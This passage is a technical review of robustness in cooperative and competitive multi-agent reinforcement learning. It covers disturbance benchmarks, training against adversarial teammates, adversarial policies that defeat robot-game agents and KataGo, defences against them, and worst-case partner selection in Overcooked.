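A team offers more ways for things to go wrong, since a fault can affect one agent or all of them, and a faulty agent also disrupts its teammates. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams for 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic control and the voltage of a power grid. They used three common algorithms, called MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and trained without any disturbance. They then froze the teams and applied 13 disturbances:

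- Six affected observations. They used random noise, a gradient attack or a learned attack, either weakly on every agent or more strongly on one.
- Six affected actions. They mixed in random actions, actions chosen to look worst at that moment, or the actions of a trained adversary, again on every agent or on one.
- One affected the environment. They drew 50 random settings of physical properties such as mass and kept the worst result.

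For each disturbance, they measured what they call robustness, the team's return during the disturbance, and resilience, its return after the disturbance stopped, starting from the state the disturbance had left behind. Including a test without any disturbance, they took 27 measurements for each team. Repeating these over 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and five random seeds gave 82,620 experiments.

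Robustness does not seem to be a single skill. Li and colleagues found that how well a team withstood one disturbance predicted how well it withstood others much better within a type of disturbance than between types. A team's results under one kind of observation attack were a fairly good guide to its results under another, but a poorer guide to its results when its actions or the environment changed. Results also carried over less well between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents.

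Li and colleagues describe the different types as uncorrelated, but their statistical tests show only that correlations were lower between types than within a type. The teams also had not been hardened, so the correlations don't show how hardening against one disturbance would affect robustness to another. Li and colleagues do point to two earlier methods where hardening failed to carry over. One produced agents that resisted altered actions but not altered observations. The other prepared agents for small disturbances to the whole team, but they failed when a large disturbance hit one agent.

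Some apparent robustness may be general competence. Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. The best algorithm also depended on the type of disturbance, with MADDPG performing better under altered actions and MAPPO and HAPPO performing better under altered observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG has this advantage because it adds random noise to actions throughout training, which prepares its agents for small errors in their actions.

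Training settings, or hyperparameters, had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Three common techniques generally lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience:

- giving all agents the same network, although this could help when the agents had identical roles;
- generalised advantage estimation, a way of estimating how much better an action was than expected;
- PopArt, which rescales the returns that a network learns to predict.

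Agents did better when the network that estimates returns learned faster than the policy, and when the activation function still responded slightly to negative inputs. Stopping training early also helped, but this result was partly guaranteed because Li and colleagues kept whichever saved version scored best on cooperation, robustness and resilience combined.

Choosing the best settings for each task raised cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues used the same kinds of score to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. But when they applied the settings to ERNIE, an existing method for hardening teams, robustness also rose, by 66%. Comparing a hardened agent with an ordinary one can therefore be misleading if their other settings differ.

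None of the 13 disturbances is an unseen partner. The resilience test comes closest to one part of that problem, because it puts agents in situations they didn't create, much as an unseen partner does. But their teammates are still the ones from training, so their conventions match.

### Preparing a team for a member that misbehaves

Other researchers train teams to keep working when an adversary occasionally takes control of a member. In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let an attacker choose which agent to attack and when. The victim then takes the action that its own network rates lowest. They limit the number of attacks per game so that the attacker can't make the task impossible.

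A team that trains against one attacker may learn to handle only that attacker. Yuan and colleagues therefore kept an archive of attackers and favoured the most damaging ones when choosing which to train against. If a new attacker behaved too much like one already in the archive, they kept one of the two at random. The team and the attackers took turns to learn. They called the method ROMANCE and tested it on six battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Averaging their results over the six battles gives these win rates:

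| How the team trained | No attack | Random forced actions | Strong unseen attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| With random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| Against one learning attacker | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Against a group of learning attackers | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against a single attacker helped the team against strong attackers but made it worse at everything else, including coping with random mistakes, which are a milder version of the same problem. Results varied a lot between training runs in some battles, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Training against varied attackers avoided the loss.

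The strong attackers in the last column came from extra runs of ROMANCE's own attack generator, which probably gave ROMANCE an advantage. But ROMANCE also generalised to more frequent attacks. In one battle, a ROMANCE team trained with at most eight forced actions still won 42% of games when the attacker was allowed 14, compared with 3% for a team trained without attacks. Recordings from another battle suggest how ROMANCE teams withstand attacks. When an attacker dragged one unit away, the ordinary team kept fighting without it, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the unit to rejoin.

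An adversary may also want something other than the worst possible result for the team, or a member may simply be faulty. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, prepare a team for this by sorting adversaries according to how much harm they would do to an ordinary team:

severity = (return with no adversary − return with this adversary) / (return with no adversary − return with the worst adversary)

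They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bands, four in most experiments, and train the most harmful adversary they can find within each band. They then train the team against all of these adversaries. Each agent also has a network with memory that estimates which teammate, if any, has been taken over and how severe the attack is. The agent's policy uses that estimate.

Kazari and Dán prove a bound for an idealised version. If there are K bands and the adversary is in band k, a policy with the best possible worst case for that band has a regret of at most

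(k/K) × (return with no adversary − return with the worst adversary)

With four bands, the regret for the mildest band is therefore at most a quarter of the full range. A single worst-case policy for all adversaries (K = 1) has no bound below the full range. The proof assumes that agents see the whole state and that training finds the exact worst-case policy for the band, so it doesn't guarantee the bound for the trained networks.

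Kazari and Dán tested their method against ten adversaries, including three that none of the compared methods had trained against. In one StarCraft battle, against an unseen adversary that tried to minimise the team's reward, an ordinary team lost every game, the best of three earlier hardening methods won 35%, and their team won 72%. Against an adversary that put more weight on behaving normally, their team won 71%, slightly less than the 74% won by one of the earlier methods. Their team also performed no worse than an ordinary team when there was no adversary. In a foraging game without an attack, their team scored 1.00 and an ordinary team 0.97, while the three earlier methods scored between 0.59 and 0.79.

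Varied adversaries alone did not produce this result. When Kazari and Dán trained a team against four fixed adversaries with different behaviour, it won only 42% of games against the unseen reward-minimising adversary. Telling the agents the true band and victim during training, instead of letting them estimate both, reduced the win rate to 34%. Kazari and Dán suggest that an agent can know the severity without knowing how an unfamiliar adversary will behave.

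*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) proposes hardening a team without any adversaries. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions)

Mutual information measures how much the histories reveal about the actions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep agents from overreacting when a teammate goes wrong, by making them depend less on what has happened so far. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the total adjusted reward is a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance with performance under worst-case attacks. It reports that the method is more robust than methods that train with adversaries, in StarCraft II and with real robots.

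With this method, resisting a faulty teammate might conflict with adapting to a stranger. Agents in the five-lever game had to use a new partner's earlier actions, and a strong penalty on using the history would discourage that.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an attack turns its victim into an unknown teammate, so their problem is a harder version of cooperating with strangers. It is harder in one respect, because a stranger wouldn't normally sabotage the team. But the victim in their experiments returns to the team's shared conventions once the attacker has used up its forced actions, whereas a stranger may follow different conventions throughout the game. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Kazari and Dán report pairing their hardened agents with agents from separate training runs.

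### The missing comparison

Searches of preprints found no study that measured both cross-play and resistance to altered observations in the same deep reinforcement learning agents. The closest match, *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024), measured both, but with different agents in different tasks.

One set of experiments attacked the observations of Atari agents trained with either A2C or PPO. When the attack affected every frame, PPO agents generally did as badly as A2C agents or worse. When it affected random frames, PPO agents tended to do better, though the difference was clear only in Pong. Another set tested unfamiliar partners by replacing members of five-agent teams in a simulated power grid with agents from a separately trained team. Replacing one or two members made little difference, but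 replacing three caused performance to fall sharply. Replacing a single member with an untrained agent reduced performance even more, which suggests that in this task a teammate's competence mattered more than its familiarity.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, come closer to testing the same agents for both kinds of robustness. They trained agents to be cautious about what their partners might do, then tested them in Overcooked with noisy partners and with partners from other training runs (cross-play). The cautious agents did much better in cross-play than agents trained to play a Nash equilibrium. But the study didn't alter observations, and its agents used a simple linear model instead of a deep network.

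Overcooked would be a good place to make the full comparison, because researchers have already attacked agents there. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes an attack that changes the kitchen's state before the agent starts. The counters normally start empty, so the attacker can only add objects. The attacker estimates how much each possible addition would disturb the network and combines the most harmful ones. A careless partner could leave the same objects on the same counters by accident, so training against this attack might help with unseen partners, but the experiments described did not include any.

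To make the comparison, researchers could train several ordinary and several hardened agents with the same settings, build a cross-play matrix for each group, and attack every agent's observations. They would also have to report self-play scores to distinguish weak play from incompatible conventions.

Hardening an agent against small input alterations may do little to prepare it for unseen partners. The Overcooked simulator gives an agent 26 numbers for each square of the kitchen, most of them a 1 or a 0 marking whether something is there. Moving a plate to another counter changes some of these numbers by 1, so a guarantee for alterations of up to 0.1 doesn't cover even one misplaced plate, let alone a partner who walks round the kitchen the other way.

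## Can an agent that beats ordinary opponents be broken by one trained against it?

Researchers have used adversarial policies to break agents that coped well with ordinary opponents, first in simulated sports and then in Go. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one frozen victim. It changes what the victim sees through its own legal moves, and these changes aren't limited to the small ones covered by guarantees against altered observations.

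### Training against a frozen victim

A frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO, a standard algorithm, and rewarded it only at the end of each game. The reward was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, and it did not encourage the attacker to play in the usual way.

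The victims were networks that other researchers had released. These networks had trained by self-play against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and tested the best one.

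The victims played four games between simulated robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots wrestle, and the one still standing after the other falls wins.
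- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

All four are zero-sum, so the saboteur problem doesn't arise in them. It does arise in STORM, a coin-collecting game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports that every victim in STORM scored zero because a plain adversarial policy collected no coins.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker won 47% of games and the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also never stood up, and it did better than normal goalkeepers against most victims.

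This trick is impossible in Sumo Humans, where falling over loses the game. There, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponent won.

The attack worked poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what it observes. The victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions, but only 15 for an ant's. This is a single comparison, though, and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which could also explain the result.

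### Strange opponents that do no harm

To test whether the runner failed simply because it had never seen a blocker on the ground, Gleave and colleagues tried two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. They won between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend, but a goalkeeper who does nothing wins whenever the kicker misses, so some of those wins may have had nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

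They also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks while the victims played a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it, and used the model to measure how probable the activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activity. Activity against the random opponent was only slightly more probable, yet the random opponent hardly ever won in most of the games. Most victims could therefore cope with observations far from anything in training, and failed only when an attacker had searched for harmful ones.

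### A runner that can't see the blocker

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The blockers' policies stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of games each blocker won.

| | Runner that sees the blocker | Runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
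| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did much worse against a normal opponent but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning by influencing what the runner saw, since physical obstruction would have stopped the runner either way. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the trained runner had not learned to ignore a blocker lying on the ground.

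The sighted runner was competitive against the normal blocker but lost badly to the adversary, and the blind runner did the reverse, so each had only one kind of robustness. The blind runner's robustness is narrow, however, because that adversary had trained against the sighted runner. An adversary trained against the blind runner might have found another way to beat it, such as tripping it.

The results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blind runner, which beats the adversary. Such a cycle is non-transitive, like rock, paper, scissors, so no single scale of playing strength can describe it. Self-play works best when beating the current opponent means getting better in general. In a non-transitive game, an agent can keep improving against copies of itself and still have a weakness that none of the copies exploits.

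### How the victims differ from overfitted agents

Lanctot and colleagues had already shown, using laser tag, that agents can depend heavily on the particular co-players they trained with. Gleave and colleagues argue that the agents they attacked are different. In their view, an overfitted agent fails with most unfamiliar co-players, whereas the agents they attacked beat a range of opponents and fail only against rare ones that have to be searched for.

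The evidence for this is uneven. Only one pair of agents was available for You Shall Not Pass, so the runner's only normal opponent was the one it had trained with. Its wins against the random and motionless blockers show that it could handle strange behaviour, but not that it could handle a competent opponent it hadn't trained with. Kick and Defend and the sumo games are a better test because they had three or four sets of agents from different seeds, but one Sumo Humans victim lost more than 62% of its games to the best normal opponent. The evidence from Go is much stronger because the victim had beaten many kinds of very strong opponents.

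### Retraining the runner

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against both blockers helped, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before the extra training.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They also beat the original runner, but by a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping it. Retraining seems to have protected the runners from attacks that work by confusing them, at least with the adversaries Gleave and colleagues trained, but not from physical attacks.

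Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, cite this result as evidence that retraining against one attacker can leave a victim worse off against others. They propose training the victim and the attacker together at different speeds, so that the victim improves its worst case instead of adapting to one attacker. They prove that their algorithm converges to the most robust policy. It produced victims that were harder to exploit than those from ordinary self-play in experiments with a small poker game and a robot sumo game.

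Liu and colleagues also consider attackers with partial control of the opponent. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the attack can change the victim's expected return by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

This bound guarantees little in long games. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, it is 20,000ε, but the return can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the attacker controls fewer than one move in 200.

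### Beating KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their sports, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control the most territory. A connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it.

Given a board position, KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

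Their attacker had the same general design as KataGo but learned only from its own moves in games against the frozen victim. When looking ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The attacker would have learned slowly if it lost every game, so it started against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

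A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

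They repeated the attack against the patched program and got a more serious result. The new attacker also beat the unpatched version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure is rough, since it comes from only 50 games and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. More search is not a practical defence anyway, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

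The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a loop around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

### Stronger than KataGo, weaker than an amateur

The attacker that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who in turn lose to KataGo. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very skilled players, which would make self-play a safe way to train them. Wang and colleagues found a cycle that includes KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in existence.

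People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make it hopeless to play against any strong player. Without retraining, the computer attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the attacker would be expected to win no games against either program.

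KataGo's developer, David Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that the weakness had already come to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs had it too. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used it to win games before their attack, although many professionals and enthusiasts had been playing with KataGo since 2019.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

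In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the loop attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different version of the loop to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

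In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later networks. They consider a Go program robust if it avoids game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make and an attacker needs a lot of computing power to beat it.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
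| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, longer loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The official KataGo networks had by then received over twice as much training on loop positions as the May 2023 network, which made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the new loop attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer then added examples of the latest attacks to its training data, but Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won more than half its games against the May 2024 network at that level of search.

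In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a loop, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training the victim.

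In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved program. With enough search, each new version of the program usually beat every attacker it had faced, but a new attacker could still beat it.

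Nine rounds gave some protection. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the ninth attacker kept winning at much higher levels of search, after using only 26% as much computing power in total as the defended program. Every attacker in the series used some kind of loop, though the loops varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle, but the program apparently had to learn many of them separately.

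The last defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a similar program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

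### Where Go robustness stands in late 2026

Later work suggests that the design of the network matters after all. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it lowered the attack's estimated probability of success from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91%. Those games came from the original attacker, though, and several of the defences above did well against that attacker but failed against a new one. We therefore can't tell much from this result about how the mixed network would do against a new attacker.

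KataGo has made a similar design change. Version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first to support transformers, and official training games began switching to them in late August. According to the training log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than the old ones, but the log includes no results against newly trained attackers. There appears to be no published attack on these networks, so nobody has shown whether they are more robust than the 2024 version.

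In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. He says the underlying research problem is still unsolved, because there can always be some unusual combination of features that the network misjudges.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game to KataGo and won the next two (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His wins are not evidence of KataGo's weakness to the loop attack, because he had a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones. The versions and conditions differed, but the contrast suggests that the loop attack depends little on general skill at Go.

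### Are these just gaps in training?

Someone might object that adversarial policies merely expose the usual gaps in training faster than an ordinary opponent would. Every trained agent does badly in some situations that training rarely covered, and the Overcooked agents that stopped working when plates appeared on the counters had this problem.

Wu's account of the loop weakness supports much of this. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two "eyes", which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, an eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a group that forms a loop, which can survive with two eyes that both look false. Such groups are rare, so a network that has learned something like this rule will almost always be right in training. Adding examples of loops fixes most of the errors, which is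 consistent with missing data being the cause.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake. But Ju and colleagues trained their 19 × 19 Go networks to imitate a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional network was still highly vulnerable in the 24 test games. Loops are presumably rare in human games too, so self-play may be only one of several reasons a network sees too few examples of them.

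Even if the weakness is a gap in training coverage, it is hard to close. Wu points out that the outcome of a fight between groups depends on how many empty points each has next to it, which of those points they share, the sizes of their eyes, and whether three or four groups are involved at once. There are too many combinations for a training set to include them all. A person can grasp the idea of a loop from a few examples and apply it to the rest. The networks apparently can't, since nine rounds of attack and defence didn't remove the weakness.

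The size of a gap also matters much less to an attacker than to an ordinary opponent. Suppose a program misjudges a position that comes up in one ordinary game out of 10,000. The mistake hardly affects its average result, and few testers would notice it. An attacker who can steer the game towards that position may win nearly every time. If all such gaps were equally common, closing 99% of them would make accidental failures about 100 times rarer, but an attacker would need only one of the remaining gaps.

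The results with random and motionless opponents in the robot games also count against the objection. Both opponents put the victims in situations far from their training, but caused almost no failures in three of the four games. Hand-written attacks on the patched version of KataGo didn't work well either. An agent can therefore handle most unfamiliar situations and still fail in a few that ordinary tests would very likely miss.

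More training may still make attacks take too much computing power to be worthwhile. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In their nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. They suggest that generating varied attacks faster, or letting the program keep learning while attackers probe it, might eventually produce a robust Go program.

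## Does training with the worst partner prepare an agent for ordinary ones?

Training against attackers made Go programs harder to beat. In a common-payoff game, the same approach tends to fail if the adversary controls the partner, because the partner can sabotage the team. One way around this is for the designers to assemble a set of reasonable partners and let the adversary decide only how often the agent trains with each one. How well this works depends on which partners are in the set and how the adversary measures which one is worst.

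### Choosing partners from a fixed set

Villin and colleagues treat training as a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary picks a probability for each partner in a finite training set. The set also includes a copy of the agent, which allows self-play. In the maximin version, the agent tries to maximise its average return under these probabilities and the adversary tries to minimise it.

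They prove that the average return under optimal play is the same whichever side commits first. A policy that acts at random is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies, so the average return is linear in each side's probabilities and the minimax theorem for zero-sum games applies. An agent that solves the game is guaranteed at least this average return with any mix of the training partners.

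The agent and the adversary have to keep adjusting to each other, because a best response to the adversary's best mix of partners can still fail with some of them. Suppose half the partners drive on the left and half on the right. An agent that always keeps left does as well on average as one that picks a side at random, but it fails with every partner who keeps right.

### How the two sides take turns

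Training starts with a random policy and equal probabilities for all partners. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent plays with the partners to estimate its return with each.
2. The adversary lowers each partner's probability in proportion to the agent's return with that partner, then adds the same amount to every probability so that they sum to 1 again.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to raise the agent's average return with the current mix.

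Suppose an agent has three equally likely partners and gets returns of 10, 6 and 2 with them. With a step size of 0.02, the adversary subtracts 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 from the probabilities and then adds 0.12 to each. The new probabilities are about 25%, 33% and 41%, so the agent will spend more time with the partner it does worst with.

In larger games, Villin and colleagues sample a few partners per round instead of using all of them. They also pick a partner completely at random 5% of the time, which keeps the estimates for rarely sampled partners up to date.

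### Why regret ignores hopeless partners

An adversary that only tries to minimize the agent's return may choose a partner nobody can work with, and the agent then learns nothing. In the minimax-regret version of the game, the adversary instead favours partners with whom the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable return.

Suppose the best attainable returns with the three partners are 16, 7 and 2. The agent's regrets are then 6, 1 and 0. It can't improve with the third partner, since no agent could score more than 2. The same step size gives probabilities of about 41%, 31% and 29%. The adversary shifts probability towards the first partner because the agent has the most left to learn with that partner, even though it already scores the most there.

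But computing regret requires knowing the best attainable return with every partner. Villin and colleagues estimated it by training a separate agent for each one, which takes a lot of computation when the set is large. Regret can also be impossible to remove. An agent that must pick a side of the road before seeing its partner will have some regret with either left-hand or right-hand drivers. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) warn in *ROTATE* that an adversary may keep returning to partners like these until the agent stops improving.

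### What the bound leaves out

The bound described earlier limits how far the worst-partner return can fall when every unseen partner behaves much like some training partner. A similar bound holds for regret, but it allows twice as large a change. Neither bound gives a stronger guarantee for the average, because the unseen partners might all resemble the agent's worst training partner. The agent's average score with them would then be about as low as its worst training score.

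The argument about similar partners also applies to policies trained without maximin, because any policy gets similar returns with partners who behave similarly. The maximin policy has the advantage of a higher worst return with the training partners.

### Results with unseen partners in two kitchens

Villin and colleagues tested the method in Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, where two chefs make tomato soup and each sees only part of the kitchen. They trained ten partners in small groups, varying how much each partner valued the other players' rewards and how strongly it avoided penalties. They made ten hidden test partners the same way with a different seed. Every agent trained with PPO for up to 40 million steps. The table gives average scores over two kitchens.

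| Partners chosen during training | Training partners: average | Unseen partners: average | Unseen partners: worst | Melting Pot partners: average | Melting Pot partners: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the maximin adversary | 266.9 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| By the minimax-regret adversary | 232.0 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| With equal probability | 209.7 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
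| Past versions of the agent | 129.9 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
| Copies of the agent (self-play) | 124.8 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

The maximin agents had the highest average score with unseen partners and also the highest worst score. In this experiment, preparing for the worst partner helped with ordinary ones.

The reason may have little to do with robustness, though. Agents that trained with an equal mix of partners should have had the highest average score with those partners, since that is almost exactly what their training rewarded. But they scored 57 points less than the maximin agents, so they can't have found the best policy in the time available. In one kitchen, they made almost no progress with at least one partner. Villin and colleagues suggest that the adversary speeds up learning by acting as a curriculum. If so, the maximin agents' advantage might shrink with longer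 training.

The worst-case protection also transferred poorly to unseen partners. The maximin agents' worst score was 225.3 with training partners but 66.0 with unseen ones, although the same procedure produced both sets. Ten training partners were evidently too few to represent the unseen ones.

Each method had only three training runs. The standard errors for the average with unseen partners were 6.2 for maximin, 15.4 for minimax regret and 19.5 for the equal mix, so minimax regret's advantage over the equal mix could be due to chance. All runs used the same ten training partners and ten test partners, so the standard errors don't show how much the results would change with different partners.

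### A policy that never learned to answer a cooperator

The same study includes a three-round prisoner's dilemma, which is small enough to calculate everything exactly, so slow learning can't explain the differences. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4 per round instead of 3, and the other payoffs are the same as in the earlier example. The nine training partners were simple rules, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and the unseen partners were 512 random variations on these rules.

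| Partners chosen during training | Training partners: average | Training partners: worst | Unseen partners: average | Unseen partners: worst | Unseen partners: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the maximin adversary | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| By the minimax-regret adversary | 8.23 | 2.26 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| With equal probability | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
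| Copies of the agent (self-play) | 7.25 | 0.47 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

With training partners, the equal mix gave the highest average score and the maximin adversary gave the highest worst-case score, as the theory predicts. Maximin also gave the highest average score with unseen partners. This may be because a partner who acts partly at random rewards cooperation and punishes defection less reliably, which makes defection safer.

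The maximin policy mostly defects. The worst partner is one that always defects, so the adversary chose that partner and the agent never trained with cooperators. According to Villin and colleagues, the policy hasn't learned how to respond when its partner cooperates.

The payoffs explain why the worst-case objective didn't correct this. Always defecting guarantees 3 points, one per round. If the agent defects in the first round and its partner cooperates, it already has 5. Nothing it does in the other two rounds can bring its total below 3, so the worst-case objective doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones in those rounds. The policy's largest regret is 9, the same as when two constant defectors play each other. Each earns 3, but would have earned 12 if both had cooperated throughout.

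Villin and colleagues point out that another policy could probably have the same worst score and do better overall. One way to look for such a policy would be to choose the one with the highest average score among policies with equal worst scores.

### When regret did worse than random choice

You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, found a less favourable result for regret. They trained Overcooked agents in 6,000 computer-generated kitchens and tested them in five new ones. One method they compared was MAESTRO, which picks pairs of environments and co-players with high estimated regret. *MAESTRO: Open-Ended Environment Design for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced the method for two-player zero-sum games and proved that, if the agent sees the whole state and training reaches equilibrium, the agent plays a Nash equilibrium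 in every environment. That guarantee doesn't extend to common-payoff games.

In cross-play between trained agents, MAESTRO and another regret-based method did worse than random choice. The best method, designed by You and colleagues, favours the pairs of kitchen and partner with the lowest return. It also did best with a human proxy in all five kitchens and with 20 people in four of them.

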